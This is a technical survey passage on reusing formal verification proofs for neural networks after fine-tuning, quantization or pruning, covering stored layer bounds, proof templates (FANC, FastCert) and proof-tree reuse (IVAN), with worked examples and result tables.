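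Most layers have far more possible orders than this one. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and the neurons in each layer can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Nothing makes training from a new random start reproduce the old order, and the new neurons may not match the old ones in any order.

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so after a short run most neurons probably still do roughly what they did before. But when Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 10%, reusing splits from the earlier verification was slower than starting from scratch on four of five networks.

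### How often verdicts change

The examples so far in which the property itself fails were built for that purpose. Measurements on trained networks show that it can also fail in practice, even when the update only rounds numbers.

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) trained a network with 890 neurons to recognise handwritten digits and then quantized it to between six and ten bits. A quantized network rounds its weights and the result of each layer's sum, so a proof in real arithmetic does not account for all of the error. They checked local robustness with one complete method for the real-valued network and another that models the rounding exactly. The checks gave an answer for every version of the network on 244 images.

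| Bits | Accuracy | Robust before, not after | Not robust before, robust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The real-valued network was 94.7% accurate, so rounding to six bits badly damaged the classifier. The six-bit network must have misclassified most of the images that lost their robustness even with unchanged pixels. The 0.4% at nine and ten bits is a single image.

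More bits don't always preserve more verdicts. Some images were robust at seven bits but not at nine or ten, because rounding can move a number up or down. Rounded to one, two and three binary places, 5/16 becomes 1/2, 1/4 and 3/8. If the property requires a value above 0.3, it holds for the exact number and for the first and third roundings but fails for the second. Giacobbe and colleagues built a network with four hidden neurons that behaves this way, so proving a property at a lower and a higher precision doesn't show that it holds at a precision in between.

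On average, coarser rounding still does more harm. *QEBVerif* (2022), which computes bounds on quantization error, also found larger errors and less robustness with fewer bits, though it presents the link as a conjecture.

A verification verdict can change without any loss of accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a network to predict students' mathematics scores out of 100 and computed the largest possible gap between its predictions for two students who were identical except for gender. The gap was 15 points at ten bits, 16 at eight, 17 at seven and 22 at six. A specification that limited the gap to 16 points would therefore hold at eight bits and fail at seven, even though the average prediction error was slightly lower at seven bits (4.14) than at eight (4.37).

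Larger changes to a model flip more verdicts. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one published image classifier replaces another, using seven that were all trained to resist small malicious changes to the pixels. Even when the new model was more robust overall, about 2% to 6% of the 2,000 test images lost their robustness. In one case, 6.3% of the images became vulnerable and 7.2% became safe, so the share on which an attack succeeded fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%.

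These models had different architectures, so most of the comparisons involve replacing a model rather than updating one with a fixed architecture. The experiments also included fine-tuning, which is closer to the problem here. One method fine-tuned a robust model on ordinary images and penalised it for departing from an older model's correct answers. In the worst case, the error on unmodified images fell from 12.89% to 5.35%, while the error under attack rose from 40.65% to 84.05%.

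Angioni and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method to prevent images from losing robustness when a model is updated. It trains on attacked images and penalises changes where the old model had resisted the attack. Averaged over ten model pairs, it reduced the share of images that lost robustness only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.7%.

All these figures come from attacks, not proofs. A successful attack on the new model is a counterexample, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the old model was robust. The old model may therefore never have been robust on some of the images counted as losses.

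### Three ways to lose a guarantee

After an update, "the guarantee no longer holds" can mean three different things, and each calls for a different response.

Retraining may have made the property false, as happens in the small network when the output weight becomes −1.6. Verification cannot then restore the guarantee, so the developer has to change the network or weaken the specification. The counterexample x = 1 is useful for either.

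The property may still hold even when the old proof fails. After the neuron swap, y is still at least 0.5 everywhere, but the old tree proves only y ≥ −0.5. More search would find a new proof.

In other cases, the old proof may still work, but nobody has checked it. With an output weight of −1.1, recomputing the final sum in each leaf is enough to restore the guarantee.

The three cases look alike before the check. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues observe that without a guarantee fixed in advance, a safety-critical model must be completely re-evaluated after each update, which is often impractical because it takes too long, costs too much or needs training data that is no longer accessible.

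Verifying the updated network can also be harder than verifying the original. Finding a violation in a ReLU network with real-valued arithmetic is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits, and computer scientists generally believe such problems are even harder.

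In the digit experiment, 223 of the 244 images were robust in real arithmetic, and 216 of those were still robust at eight bits. To find the seven that weren't, Giacobbe and colleagues ran a new search for each image, which took a median of 3 hours and 41 minutes. They reused nothing from the real-valued proofs.

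## Rechecking only the changed layers: stored bounds in perception networks

Developers of self-driving cars repeatedly fine-tune the networks that interpret camera images as the cars meet scenes unlike anything in the training data. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) asked how much of an earlier safety proof remains valid after each update. They allow fine-tuning to change the weights and the specification's input set to grow to include the new scenes, but they keep the condition on the output the same.

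They assume that the old verification run left behind at least one of the following: a set of possible values for every layer, a simpler network that stands in for the real one, or a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Their experiment tested only the sets of layer values.

### Checking each layer against its stored set

Call the stored sets S₁ to Sₙ, one for each layer of the old network. S₁ contains every value the first layer can produce on the specified inputs. Each later set contains every value its layer can produce from any point in the set before it, and Sₙ contains only safe outputs. After fine-tuning, the verifier checks the new weights against the old sets:

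1. The new first layer must map every specified input into S₁.
2. Each new middle layer must map every point of the stored set before it into its own stored set.
3. The new last layer must map every point of Sₙ₋₁ to a safe output.

If all these checks succeed, the new network meets the specification. Every specified input lands in S₁ after the first layer, so it lands in S₂ after the second, and so on to a safe output.

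Each check uses only one layer and two stored sets, so the checks can run in parallel. With a processor for every layer, the total time is that of the slowest check. Ordinary bound propagation has to go through the layers in order, because computing the bounds on layer 5 requires the bounds on layer 4.

The small network y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) can serve as an example again, now with x between −0.5 and 0.5 and an assumed stored range of [0, 0.7] for both hidden neurons. This range is wider than necessary, since neither neuron exceeds 0.5, but it still proves the property because y is at least 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.7 = 0.1. An update then adds a bias of 0.2 to both hidden neurons. ReLU(x + 0.2) and ReLU(−x + 0.2) both stay within [0, 0.7], and the output layer hasn't changed, so the old conclusion still holds.

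A bias of 0.3 changes both ranges to [0, 0.8], and the check fails. The property still holds, with y never below 0.7, but the stored box again allows the two neurons to vary independently.

The check is sound for any update, however large, because it always uses the new weights. When two neurons swap positions, as in the previous section, a neuron with values in [1, 3] moves to a position whose stored range is [0, 1], so the verifier rejects the stored set instead of accepting a faulty proof.

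When a check fails, the verifier may not have to start again. Cheng and Yan let it replace the failing set with a larger one and pass that set forward through the new layers. If the result falls inside a later stored set, the old sets cover the rest of the network. Suppose the update gives neuron 1 a bias of 0.3 and neuron 2 a bias of 0.2. The larger set has h1 in [0, 0.8] and h2 in [0, 0.7], which gives y ≥ 0 and just meets the requirement. With a bias of 0.3 on both neurons, the lower bound on y is −0.1, and the verifier has to determine whether the network can actually reach the added hidden values. In the worst case, the check fails at the first layer and the enlarged set never fits inside a later stored set, so the verifier has to check the whole network again.

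### Room for change costs margin

The stored range [0, 0.7] survived an update only because it was wider than the old network needed. Choosing a different upper end gives a different balance:

| Stored range for both neurons | Largest bias both can gain | Proved about y |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | 0 | y ≥ 0.5 |
| [0, 0.6] | 0.1 | y ≥ 0.3 |
| [0, 0.7] | 0.2 | y ≥ 0.1 |
| [0, 0.75] | 0.25 | y ≥ 0 |
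| [0, 0.8] | 0.3 | y ≥ −0.1, no proof |

Widening the hidden layer's stored range by 0.1 reduces the margin at the output by 0.2. The range [0, 0.8] would allow the bias of 0.3, but it is too wide to prove the output property, so there would be no proof to reuse. Changes to the output layer also reduce this margin. With a stored range of [0, 0.7], the output bias can fall by only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for [0, 0.5].

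In deeper networks, wider sets also make more neurons unstable. Das and colleagues point out that a neuron that is unstable within a small set is also unstable within any larger set that contains it. A set wide enough to cover many cases therefore has the unstable neurons of all of them, and the bounds get looser with each layer until they may be too loose to prove anything. Their experiments reused sets across many questions about one unchanged network, so they don't test whether the sets still hold after retraining. But when few questions fell inside the stored sets, trying to reuse them made verification 1% to 14% slower than ignoring them.

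Sets computed by plain interval propagation leave no room for a neuron's range to grow when the verifier checks one layer at a time. If a layer's input set is a box, intervals already give the exact range of each neuron, so a more precise method can't do better. In the small network, a stored range of [0, 0.5] rules out even a bias of 0.001. Developers can widen the sets deliberately, as the template methods in the next section do, or the verifier can check several layers together.

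Cheng and Yan's reason for checking layers together is that interval methods start to lose precision after two ReLU layers, which leaves slack for an exact method to recover. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 feed three hidden neurons, which feed a fourth:

n1 = ReLU(x1 − 2·x2), n2 = ReLU(−2·x1 + x2), n3 = ReLU(x1 − x2), n4 = ReLU(2·n1 + 2·n2 − n3).

Interval analysis lets n1 and n2 both reach 3 at once, which puts n4 in [0, 12]. When the input range grows to [−1, 1.1], the interval for n4 grows to [0, 12.4] and no longer fits in the stored set. An exact solver finds that n4 never exceeds 6.2, because n1 and n2 can't both be large at the same time. The old proof therefore covers the larger input range, and the solver has to handle only four neurons, however many layers follow.

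The same idea works after the weights change. In a six-layer network, the verifier could keep only S₂ and S₄ and check the layers in three groups of two. Layer 1 may then produce values outside S₁, provided layer 2 maps them into S₂. Longer groups allow more possible updates but make each check harder, and checking the whole network as one group means verifying it from scratch.

### Lipschitz constants and simpler networks

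When the weights stay fixed and only the input set grows, the verifier can sometimes skip the hidden layers by using a Lipschitz constant, a number ℓ such that two outputs never differ by more than ℓ times the distance between their inputs. Cheng and Yan take a network with two inputs, each between 1 and 2, and extend both ranges by 0.01 at each end. Every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one. If ℓ is 100, the output can move by at most 2, so a stored output range of [1, 8] becomes [−1, 10]. This is within the safe range of [−10, 10], so the property still holds.

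The method needs a small constant. Newhouse and colleagues found a bound of 7,618.8 for an ordinarily trained image classifier, and with that bound the same 0.02 would allow the output to move by about 152. The constant also applies to only one set of weights, so the verifier would need a new constant after fine-tuning.

A network abstraction is a simpler network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. If the simpler network is safe, so is the original. If the simpler network is also an abstraction of the fine-tuned version, the old safety proof applies to that version too.

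The formula 1 + x is an abstraction of the small network on [−0.5, 0.5]. Its outputs fill [0.5, 1.5], while the network's outputs lie in [1, 1.5]. After both hidden neurons gain a bias of 0.3, the network's outputs lie in [0.7, 0.9], so the abstraction still covers them even though the stored box failed. But reusing the abstraction requires proving this new range, which here is no easier than proving the property directly. The approach saves work only if the procedure that simplified the old network can quickly turn the new one into the same simple network.

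### A model car and its camera

Cheng and Yan tested the layer checks on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a lane by camera. Its network takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the horizontal position of the next point to drive towards. They first trained the network to classify everyday images, then replaced its last layer and trained it on labelled pictures of the track.

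They verified only the layers after the convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, largely because existing tools couldn't handle the full network. The input set was therefore a range for each value those convolutional layers output. They set each range by taking the smallest and largest values over the whole data set and adding a buffer. When the car later drove round the track and an image produced a value outside its range, they widened the range, which created a larger input set to verify.

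To change the weights, they fine-tuned the network repeatedly, each time starting from the latest version, and kept the convolutional weights fixed. They computed the stored sets with ReluVal, a verifier based on a refined form of interval analysis. They split the verified layers into two parts. When only the input set grew, they could stop once they had shown that the first part's outputs stayed within its stored set. When the weights changed, they had to check both parts, which they did in parallel. All times below are percentages of the original verification time.

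| Case | Larger input set | New weights, parts in parallel | New weights, one processor (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.27% | 37.52% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 0.72% | 4.19% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 0.16% | 4.68% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 1.34% | 8.52% | 17.0% |

Cheng and Yan attribute the 37.52% to the first network already being quick to verify. Their figures for new weights count only the slower of the two parts, so the last column doubles them to give the longest a single processor could need.

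The old conclusion carried over every time, so the experiment doesn't show how often fine-tuning pushes a network out of its stored sets or how much time a failed attempt adds. The updates were also small by design, since Cheng and Yan have in mind fine-tuning with a very low learning rate, such as 0.001.

Keeping the convolutions fixed also mattered because the recorded ranges describe what the convolutional part produced on known images. No proof guarantees that a new image will produce values within these ranges. Cheng, Huang and colleagues had used such ranges in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for a driving network developed by Audi. They explain that verification over every possible image always finds counterexamples that no camera would see in practice, such as pictures without texture. Their proof instead assumes that the values stay within the recorded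 ranges, and a monitor in the car warns when a value falls outside them. If fine-tuning changed the convolutions, the same images would produce different values, and developers would have to record the ranges again before any stored proof could apply.

Separate ranges for each value were often too loose for the Audi network, so Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. They could then prove, under the monitored assumption, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on in that case, and suspected a flaw in the network itself.

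### Proofs with room for new weights

Wei and Liu's 2021 work on online verification deals with systems whose specifications or weights keep changing during use. Das and colleagues classify it as incomplete verification of relatively small networks in which the last layer changes. Wei and Liu combine three ways of reducing computation.

One way to reuse an earlier run is to keep the pieces into which it divided the input set. Suppose the verifier proved the original small network on [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately, and the input set then shifts from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 1.1]. The old pieces cover everything up to 1, so only [1, 1.1] is new, where y is at least 0.4.

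Another option is to run the proof with intervals in place of exact weights, so that it tolerates small updates. On [−0.5, 0.5], if each hidden bias can be anything from 0 to 0.2 and each output weight anything from −1.05 to −1, the hidden values stay within [0, 0.7] and y is at least 1.5 − 2 × 1.05 × 0.7 = 0.03. If fine-tuning then produces biases of 0.1 and 0.2 and output weights of −1.02 and −1, checking that each of these four values lies in its interval is enough to confirm the property.

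This test is faster than a layer check but accepts fewer updates. For example, the test rejects a hidden bias of −0.1 because it lies outside the interval, although it only lowers the neuron's values and would pass the layer check against [0, 0.7]. The weight intervals also reduce the margin, as wider layer sets do. Later methods search for the largest usable intervals before fine-tuning begins.

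Finally, when only the last layer changes, the verifier recomputes just the output, and the stored sets need no spare room.

Wei and Liu report speedups of up to 100 times, but this is the best case for a framework that handles changes to specifications as well as weights. It is therefore a poor estimate of the usual speedup after fine-tuning.

### From stored bounds to exact solvers

Stored sets are harder to reuse after full fine-tuning than in either group's setting, because every layer changes and a single failed check breaks the chain of checks. Cheng and Yan suggested looking at exact solvers next, but noted that these solvers speed up their search by deriving extra constraints, which can become invalid when the input set grows.

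*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) addresses changes to a network's weights. Solvers for ordinary logic problems reuse earlier work when a few constraints change and the rest stay exactly the same. This doesn't carry over to neural networks, because an update can alter every constraint slightly. The paper's tool, DeepInc, builds on the exact verifier Marabou. For each case that the old run ruled out, DeepInc stores the assumptions about which neurons are active or inactive, along with the equation that led to the contradiction. It then rebuilds that equation with the new weights, tightens the bounds on its variables and tests whether the contradiction remains.

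Ugare and colleagues reuse the splits themselves in IVAN, which a later section covers. Tang (2024), in *Improved Incremental Verification for Neural Networks*, added information from the old run's bounding steps and prioritized the cases in which the old network had failed, to try to find a counterexample early. Its tool was up to 7.71 times as fast as IVAN on networks trained on two standard image datasets.

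DeepInc was faster than a fresh run in most of its tests with small updates. When the property held both before and after the update, it was sometimes faster by several orders of magnitude. Where it was slower, Yang and colleagues found evidence that a numerically small update had substantially changed the network's behaviour and made the new problem harder to solve.

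## Moving proof templates to quantized and pruned networks

Cheng and Yan stored a set of values for every layer and used the sets to answer one verification query about an updated network. A template needs only one layer, and it saves time when many similar queries fall inside it. Some robustness properties produce hundreds of such queries for a single image.

### Sharing a proof between queries on one network

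In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) developed the method for networks with fixed weights. One property they verify involves an attacker who can repaint any 2×2 block of pixels. A 28×28 image has 27 × 27 = 729 positions for the block, and the verifier has to prove the property separately for each one.

These 729 input sets differ, but after a few layers their hidden values often lie inside a box computed for a different change, in which every pixel moves slightly. Fischer and colleagues measured this on a digit classifier with five layers of 100 neurons. When every pixel could move by up to a tenth of its range, the box contained 61% of the block queries after the first layer and 83% after the fifth. They suggest this happens because bounds widen from layer to layer, which makes containment more likely, and because a trained network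 gradually drops pixel detail, so similar images end up with similar hidden values.

Their procedure for one image has four steps:

1. Find the largest change to all pixels at once that the verifier can still prove harmless.
2. Take the box of hidden values at layer k for that change, and shrink it until the verifier can prove the property for the whole box. This box is the template.
3. Propagate each query to layer k only, and test whether its hidden values lie inside the template.
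4. If they do, stop. Otherwise, continue to the output as usual.

In the small network, y = 1.5 − h1 − h2, with h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). If x can move by up to ε around 0, both hidden neurons stay in [0, ε], so the verifier can prove y ≥ 1.5 − 2ε. The largest usable ε is 0.75, which gives the template [0, 0.75] for both neurons. A query with x in [−0.5, 0.5] keeps both neurons in [0, 0.5], inside the template, so the verifier stops at the hidden layer. A query with x in [0.6, 0.8] puts h1 in [0.6, 0.8], partly outside the template, so the verifier continues to the output and proves y ≥ 0.7.

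Using templates never loses a proof, because step 4 runs the ordinary verification on any query that misses the template. Fischer and colleagues propagate zonotopes, which are tighter than intervals, but store the templates as boxes. Testing whether a shape lies in a box takes about two comparisons per neuron, while testing whether one zonotope lies in another is impractically slow. Turning a zonotope into a box enlarges it, so step 2 has to shrink the result.

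On a digit classifier with seven layers of 200 neurons, one template at each of layers 2 and 3 matched 94.1% of the block queries and cut the time per image from 2.14 to 1.11 seconds. Using four templates raised the match rate to 95.0%, but verification then took 3.49 seconds, longer than with no templates. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one template matched 33.7% of the queries, and the verifier could prove only 42.2% in total. Speedups ranged from 1.2 to 2 times for the block property and reached 2.9 times for combined changes in rotation, contrast and brightness, which the verifier handles by splitting the range of changes into many small pieces.

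### Carrying templates to a new network

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended proof templates to networks with changed weights a year before IVAN. Its tool, FANC, is meant for developers who compress one network in several ways and want to know how robust each version is.

A template made on the old network proves nothing about the new one, because its proof used the old weights of the later layers. FANC therefore treats old templates as candidates:

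1. **Generate.** FANC divides the image into square regions and makes one template per region, by finding how far the pixels in that region can move before the old network's proof fails.
2. **Adjust.** It runs the unchanged image through the new network up to layer k, draws a box of fixed radius around the resulting hidden values, and widens each template just enough to include that box.
3. **Check.** It propagates each widened template through the remaining layers of the new network and discards those that fail.
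4. **Stop early.** It propagates each query through the new network to layer k and stops if the query falls inside a surviving template. Otherwise it completes the proof in the ordinary way.

Suppose an update changes both output weights of the small network from −1 to −1.1. The template [0, 0.75] now gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1.1 × 1.5 = −0.15, so it fails the check. Shrinking it to [0, 0.68] gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1.1 × 1.36 = 0.004, which passes. The smaller template still covers the query x in [−0.5, 0.5], whose hidden intervals are [0, 0.5].

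Fischer and colleagues repair a template on an unchanged network by shrinking it. FANC would instead discard the failed template and rely on others. FANC also makes such failures less common by searching coarsely for the size of the pixel change, trying only 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the small network, this search would stop at 0.5 and produce the template [0, 0.5], which still covers the query and gives y ≥ 0.4 with the new output weights. Ugare and colleagues found that templates slightly smaller than the largest possible ones often carried over to more networks.

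Widening helps when an update changes the layers before the template. For example, a template might be [0, 0.6] for both neurons, and an update might add a bias of 0.15 to each while leaving the output weights at −1. The query x in [−0.5, 0.5] then has hidden intervals [0, 0.65], which no longer fit in the template. The unperturbed input x = 0 gives hidden values of 0.15 and 0.15, and widening the template to include a box of radius 0.5 around them extends it to [−0.35, 0.65]. The widened template covers the query and gives y ≥ 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2. FANC needs only one ordinary run of the network to find where to widen, which is far less work than propagating a whole set of inputs.

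FANC is sound because steps 3 and 4 both use the new weights, as Cheng and Yan's layer checks do. A poor template wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

### How close the networks have to be

FANC requires the two networks to have the same architecture. Ugare and colleagues measure how close they are by running sample images through both and comparing the outputs of each layer. For image X and layer k, the distance is

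‖old output − new output‖ / ‖old output‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the largest absolute entry. The closeness constant c is the largest such distance over all layers and all sample images. A value of 0.1 means that at every layer, no neuron's value moved by more than a tenth of that layer's largest value.

FANC has no fixed limit on c, and its soundness doesn't depend on c. The constant covers only the sample images, so an altered image inside the specification could produce a larger difference. It is useful in practice because it takes very little time to compute and, for versions of the same network, a larger c usually means a smaller speedup.

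FANC probably couldn't reuse its templates on a network retrained from a new random start, even if the network computed the same function. In the earlier example, a third neuron, ReLU(x + 2), with an output weight of 0, swaps places with neuron 1. For x in [−0.75, 0.75], the stored template allows values from 1.25 to 2.75 in the third position. That position now holds ReLU(x), which is 0 at x = 0 and has an output weight of −1. Widening the template to include 0 leaves its upper end at 2.75, so the proved bound falls to y ≥ 1.5 − 0.75 − 2.75 = −2. FANC would discard the template and verify every query in full.

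### Results on quantized networks

Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that FANC uses, on four image classifiers. Two were for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and two were for CIFAR-10. They rounded the weights to 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers and 8-bit integers. They then verified robustness to rotation, brightening, repainted blocks, and changes to any three pixels, taken either from a sample of combinations or from the centre of the image.

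With templates already made, FANC was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ, with a median speedup of 1.55 times. The largest speedup was for brightening on a digit classifier with 16-bit floating-point weights, where the average time fell from 38.1 to 9.2 seconds.

These figures exclude the time needed to make the templates. When Ugare and colleagues included that time and measured verification of the original network and one quantized version together, FANC was between 0.99 and 2.35 times as fast as DeepZ. Part of the gain comes from using the templates on the original network too. A developer who has already verified the original without templates would have to make them just to verify the new version. The last column below shows results for that case, calculated from the reported times for the block property and 8-bit weights.

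| Network | Closeness c | Queries matched | Speedup, templates ready | Speedup, templates made for this version alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 0.038 | 91% | 2.63 | 1.33 |
| Digits, convolutional | 0.116 | 68% | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 0.23 | 54% | 1.13 | 0.82 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 0.036 | 46% | 1.28 | 1.01 |

For a single update, only the first network gains much. The method becomes more worthwhile with each further version because all versions share the same templates.

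The table also shows why c can't be compared between networks. The convolutional photograph classifier barely changed, yet fewer than half its queries matched. The paper gives c for the fully connected photograph classifier as 0.23 in its results table and 1.92 in its text, though both describe this network as the one that moved furthest from its original.

Many templates failed the check on the new network. On the fully connected digit classifier, about a quarter failed even with 16-bit floating-point weights, when c was only 0.0000002. These templates were probably already too large after FANC turned zonotopes into boxes and widened them, since rounding can hardly be the cause at that value of c. On the fully connected photograph classifier, 54% passed after 16-bit rounding but only 28% passed after 8-bit rounding.

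Making several templates per image partly protects against these failures. It made FANC between 1.04 and 1.27 times as fast on average as using one template for the whole image, depending on the type of attack and compression. Widening the templates also helped, raising the overall speedup from 1.26x to 1.5x.

The quantized networks in these experiments store rounded weights but convert them back to floating-point numbers for arithmetic. The proofs therefore don't cover networks that also round each layer's sums, such as the digit classifier in Giacobbe and colleagues' study of flipped verdicts.

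### Results on pruned networks

For pruning, Ugare and colleagues repeatedly removed the smallest weights in each fully connected layer, a further 10% at a time, until 90% were gone. They verified each version against repainted blocks on ten images. FANC was up to 2.8 times as fast as DeepZ, with a median of 1.48, again with templates ready. The two digit classifiers show how the gain ends:

| Weights removed | Fully connected: c | Speedup | Convolutional: c | Speedup |
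|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.069 | 2.77 | 0.039 | 1.51 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 2.78 | 0.086 | 1.49 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.09 | 0.16 | 1.48 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| 90% | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The fully connected network lost nearly all its speedup between 60% and 70%. A template either passes the check or fails it, so a small further change can probably remove most of the speedup at once. The convolutional network still had its full speedup at the same c of 0.16, so a developer needs earlier measurements on the same network to predict the speedup from c.

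On the four classifiers, FANC was 1.36 to 1.73 times as fast as DeepZ across all ten networks in the series, including the unpruned one and counting the time to make templates. This use suits FANC best because one set of templates is reused across ten networks, with hundreds of queries per image on each.

### When templates cost more than they save

Das and colleagues give a formula for the speedup on one network, similar to one by Fischer and colleagues. Suppose the network has L layers that all take equally long to verify, and there are r queries and m templates at layer k. Let ρ be the share of queries that match a template. Let G be the time to make one template, and C the time to compare a query with one template, both measured in full verifications of one query. A matched query skips L − k of the L layers, so the speedup is

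S = 1 / (1 + G·m/r + C·m − ρ·(L − k)/L).

Take a seven-layer network with one template at layer 2 and 729 queries. Let G be 10, since FANC typically needed five to ten attempts to make a template, and assume that C is 0.05. If 90% of the queries match, the formula gives

S = 1 / (1 + 0.014 + 0.05 − 0.643) ≈ 2.4.

If only 2% match, the saving no longer pays for the comparisons:

S = 1 / (1 + 0.014 + 0.05 − 0.014) ≈ 0.95.

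The break-even point is a match rate of about 9%. Match rates usually rise in later layers, but a match there skips less of the verification. A template at layer 6 that matched 99% of queries would give a speedup of only 1.08.

The formula also explains why the method doesn't help with the most studied property, in which every pixel's value may change slightly. That property produces one query per image, so r is 1 and making a template takes about ten times as long as answering the query. Templates made before an update don't help either, because FANC would have to propagate the template through the new network's later layers, which takes about as long as propagating the query through them. Ugare and colleagues report no overall speedup for this property.

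Real layers don't all take equally long. The formula limits a template at layer 2 of 7 to a 3.5-fold speedup, but FANC reached 4.1-fold on a network with that arrangement, probably because zonotopes become more complicated in later layers.

### Jointly stable neurons

The match rate determines most of these outcomes, and Das and colleagues investigated what it depends on. A template has the unstable neurons of every query it covers, so the match rate depends heavily on whether the queries are unstable at the same neurons.

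Their measure, the share of jointly stable neurons, is the fraction of neurons in a layer that are stable in at least a fraction p of the queries, where p is a threshold. Suppose a layer has 200 neurons, and each of 100 queries leaves five of them unstable. If the same five are unstable every time, 97.5% of neurons are jointly stable at every threshold, and a template for all the queries needs only five unstable neurons. If the instabilities are spread evenly over the layer, each neuron is unstable in two or three queries. The measure is then 100% at a threshold of 97% and zero at a threshold of 100%, and a template for all the queries would have 200 unstable neurons.

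Das and colleagues measured this on seven-layer networks trained in six ways, using 100 images per network. In nearly all cases, layers with more jointly stable neurons had higher match rates. The main exceptions were early layers of two photograph classifiers, where most neurons were jointly stable but few queries matched. Two queries can have the same active neurons and still have intervals too different for one box to contain both.

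Match rates depended heavily on the training method. Networks trained by the four methods that aim for provable robustness generally had higher match rates than networks trained in the ordinary way or on attacked images without any proof. On digits, the gap was clearest in the early layers, where a match saves the most work, and on photographs it persisted through all layers. Match rates also varied among the provable methods. At layer 2 of the digit classifiers, one reached roughly 80% and another less than 60%.

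This makes the earlier speedups look better. Fischer and colleagues used the same provable training method as the FANC team for their block-property networks. Ugare and colleagues left out ordinarily trained networks because DeepZ usually failed to verify even the original networks.

### Choosing templates by sampling

FastCert, the tool that Das and colleagues built, decides for each image whether to use templates at all. It makes one, two or four trial templates at each promising layer and tests them on 200 sample queries. The formula gives the lowest match rate at which a layer would save time:

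lowest useful ρ = (G·m/r + C·m) × L/(L − k).

FastCert keeps the layers that reach this rate. If none do, it verifies the image without templates.

Das and colleagues tested it on robustness to changes in any three pixels. Two existing tools reduce this problem to many queries about larger groups of pixels, sometimes more than 100. This works because a network that is robust to changes in a large group is also robust to changes in every smaller group within it. Each network required 750,000 queries about ten images. For comparison, they also ran the fixed policy from earlier work, with one template at layer 2 and one at layer 3. The table shows six of the 48 comparisons, all with DeepZ and the same query generator. Speedups are relative to using no templates.

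| Network and training | Fixed: matched | Fixed: speedup | FastCert: matched | FastCert: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, provable (large) | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, ordinary | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| Digits, attacked images | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| Photographs, provable (large) | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| Photographs, attacked images | 0.0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
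| Photographs, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.99 |

Where few queries matched, the fixed policy slowed verification by 10.1% on average and by up to 14%. FastCert reduced the average slowdown in these cases to 1.6%, which was the time it spent on sampling. Across all 48 comparisons, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy, and it was slower in only one. A low match rate can come from a poor choice of layer. For the digit classifier trained on attacked images, templates at layers 2 and 3 were useless, but FastCert found better layers for them.

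All of this sharing took place between queries on one unchanged network, so applying the results to updated networks is an inference. FANC also needs queries to match after an update, so widely scattered instabilities should hurt it too. An update can also invalidate the templates, which can't happen when the weights stay fixed. FastCert's sampling could in principle run on an updated network once FANC had discarded the invalid templates, but Das and colleagues didn't test that combination.

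Templates help little with queries the bounding method can't prove. On the ordinary photograph classifier in the last row of the table, DeepZ left 45.7% of the queries undecided. A complete verifier would have to split them into cases, and the record of those splits can also be reused after an update.

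## Reusing the search tree: IVAN

A complete verifier may have to split a hard query into hundreds of cases. IVAN, which Ugare and colleagues presented in 2023, speeds up a single hard query by starting from the old network's proof tree. It works on top of branch-and-bound verifiers and remains complete.

### Why any old tree is a sound start

Each branch of a proof tree adds one assumption, either that a certain neuron's input is at least zero or that it is below zero. Each assumption identifies the neuron by position and contains no weights, so it can be stated for any network with the same architecture.

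Ugare and colleagues prove that the property holds on the whole input set exactly when it holds at every leaf of such a tree. They prove this by induction on the number of splits. A tree without splits has one leaf, which is the original problem. Splitting a leaf on a neuron replaces it with two leaves, one for the case where the neuron's input is negative and one for the case where it isn't, so together they cover exactly the inputs that the old leaf covered.

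IVAN therefore keeps the tree but recomputes the bounds at its leaves with the new weights. If every leaf passes, the property holds. IVAN splits any undecided leaf further in the usual way and stops if it finds a real counterexample. Each path through the tree splits a neuron at most once, so the search always ends.

The lemma applies to any tree over the same neurons, including one from a run that timed out or from a network with completely different weights. Reusing a bad tree can make verification much slower, but it cannot lead to a false proof.

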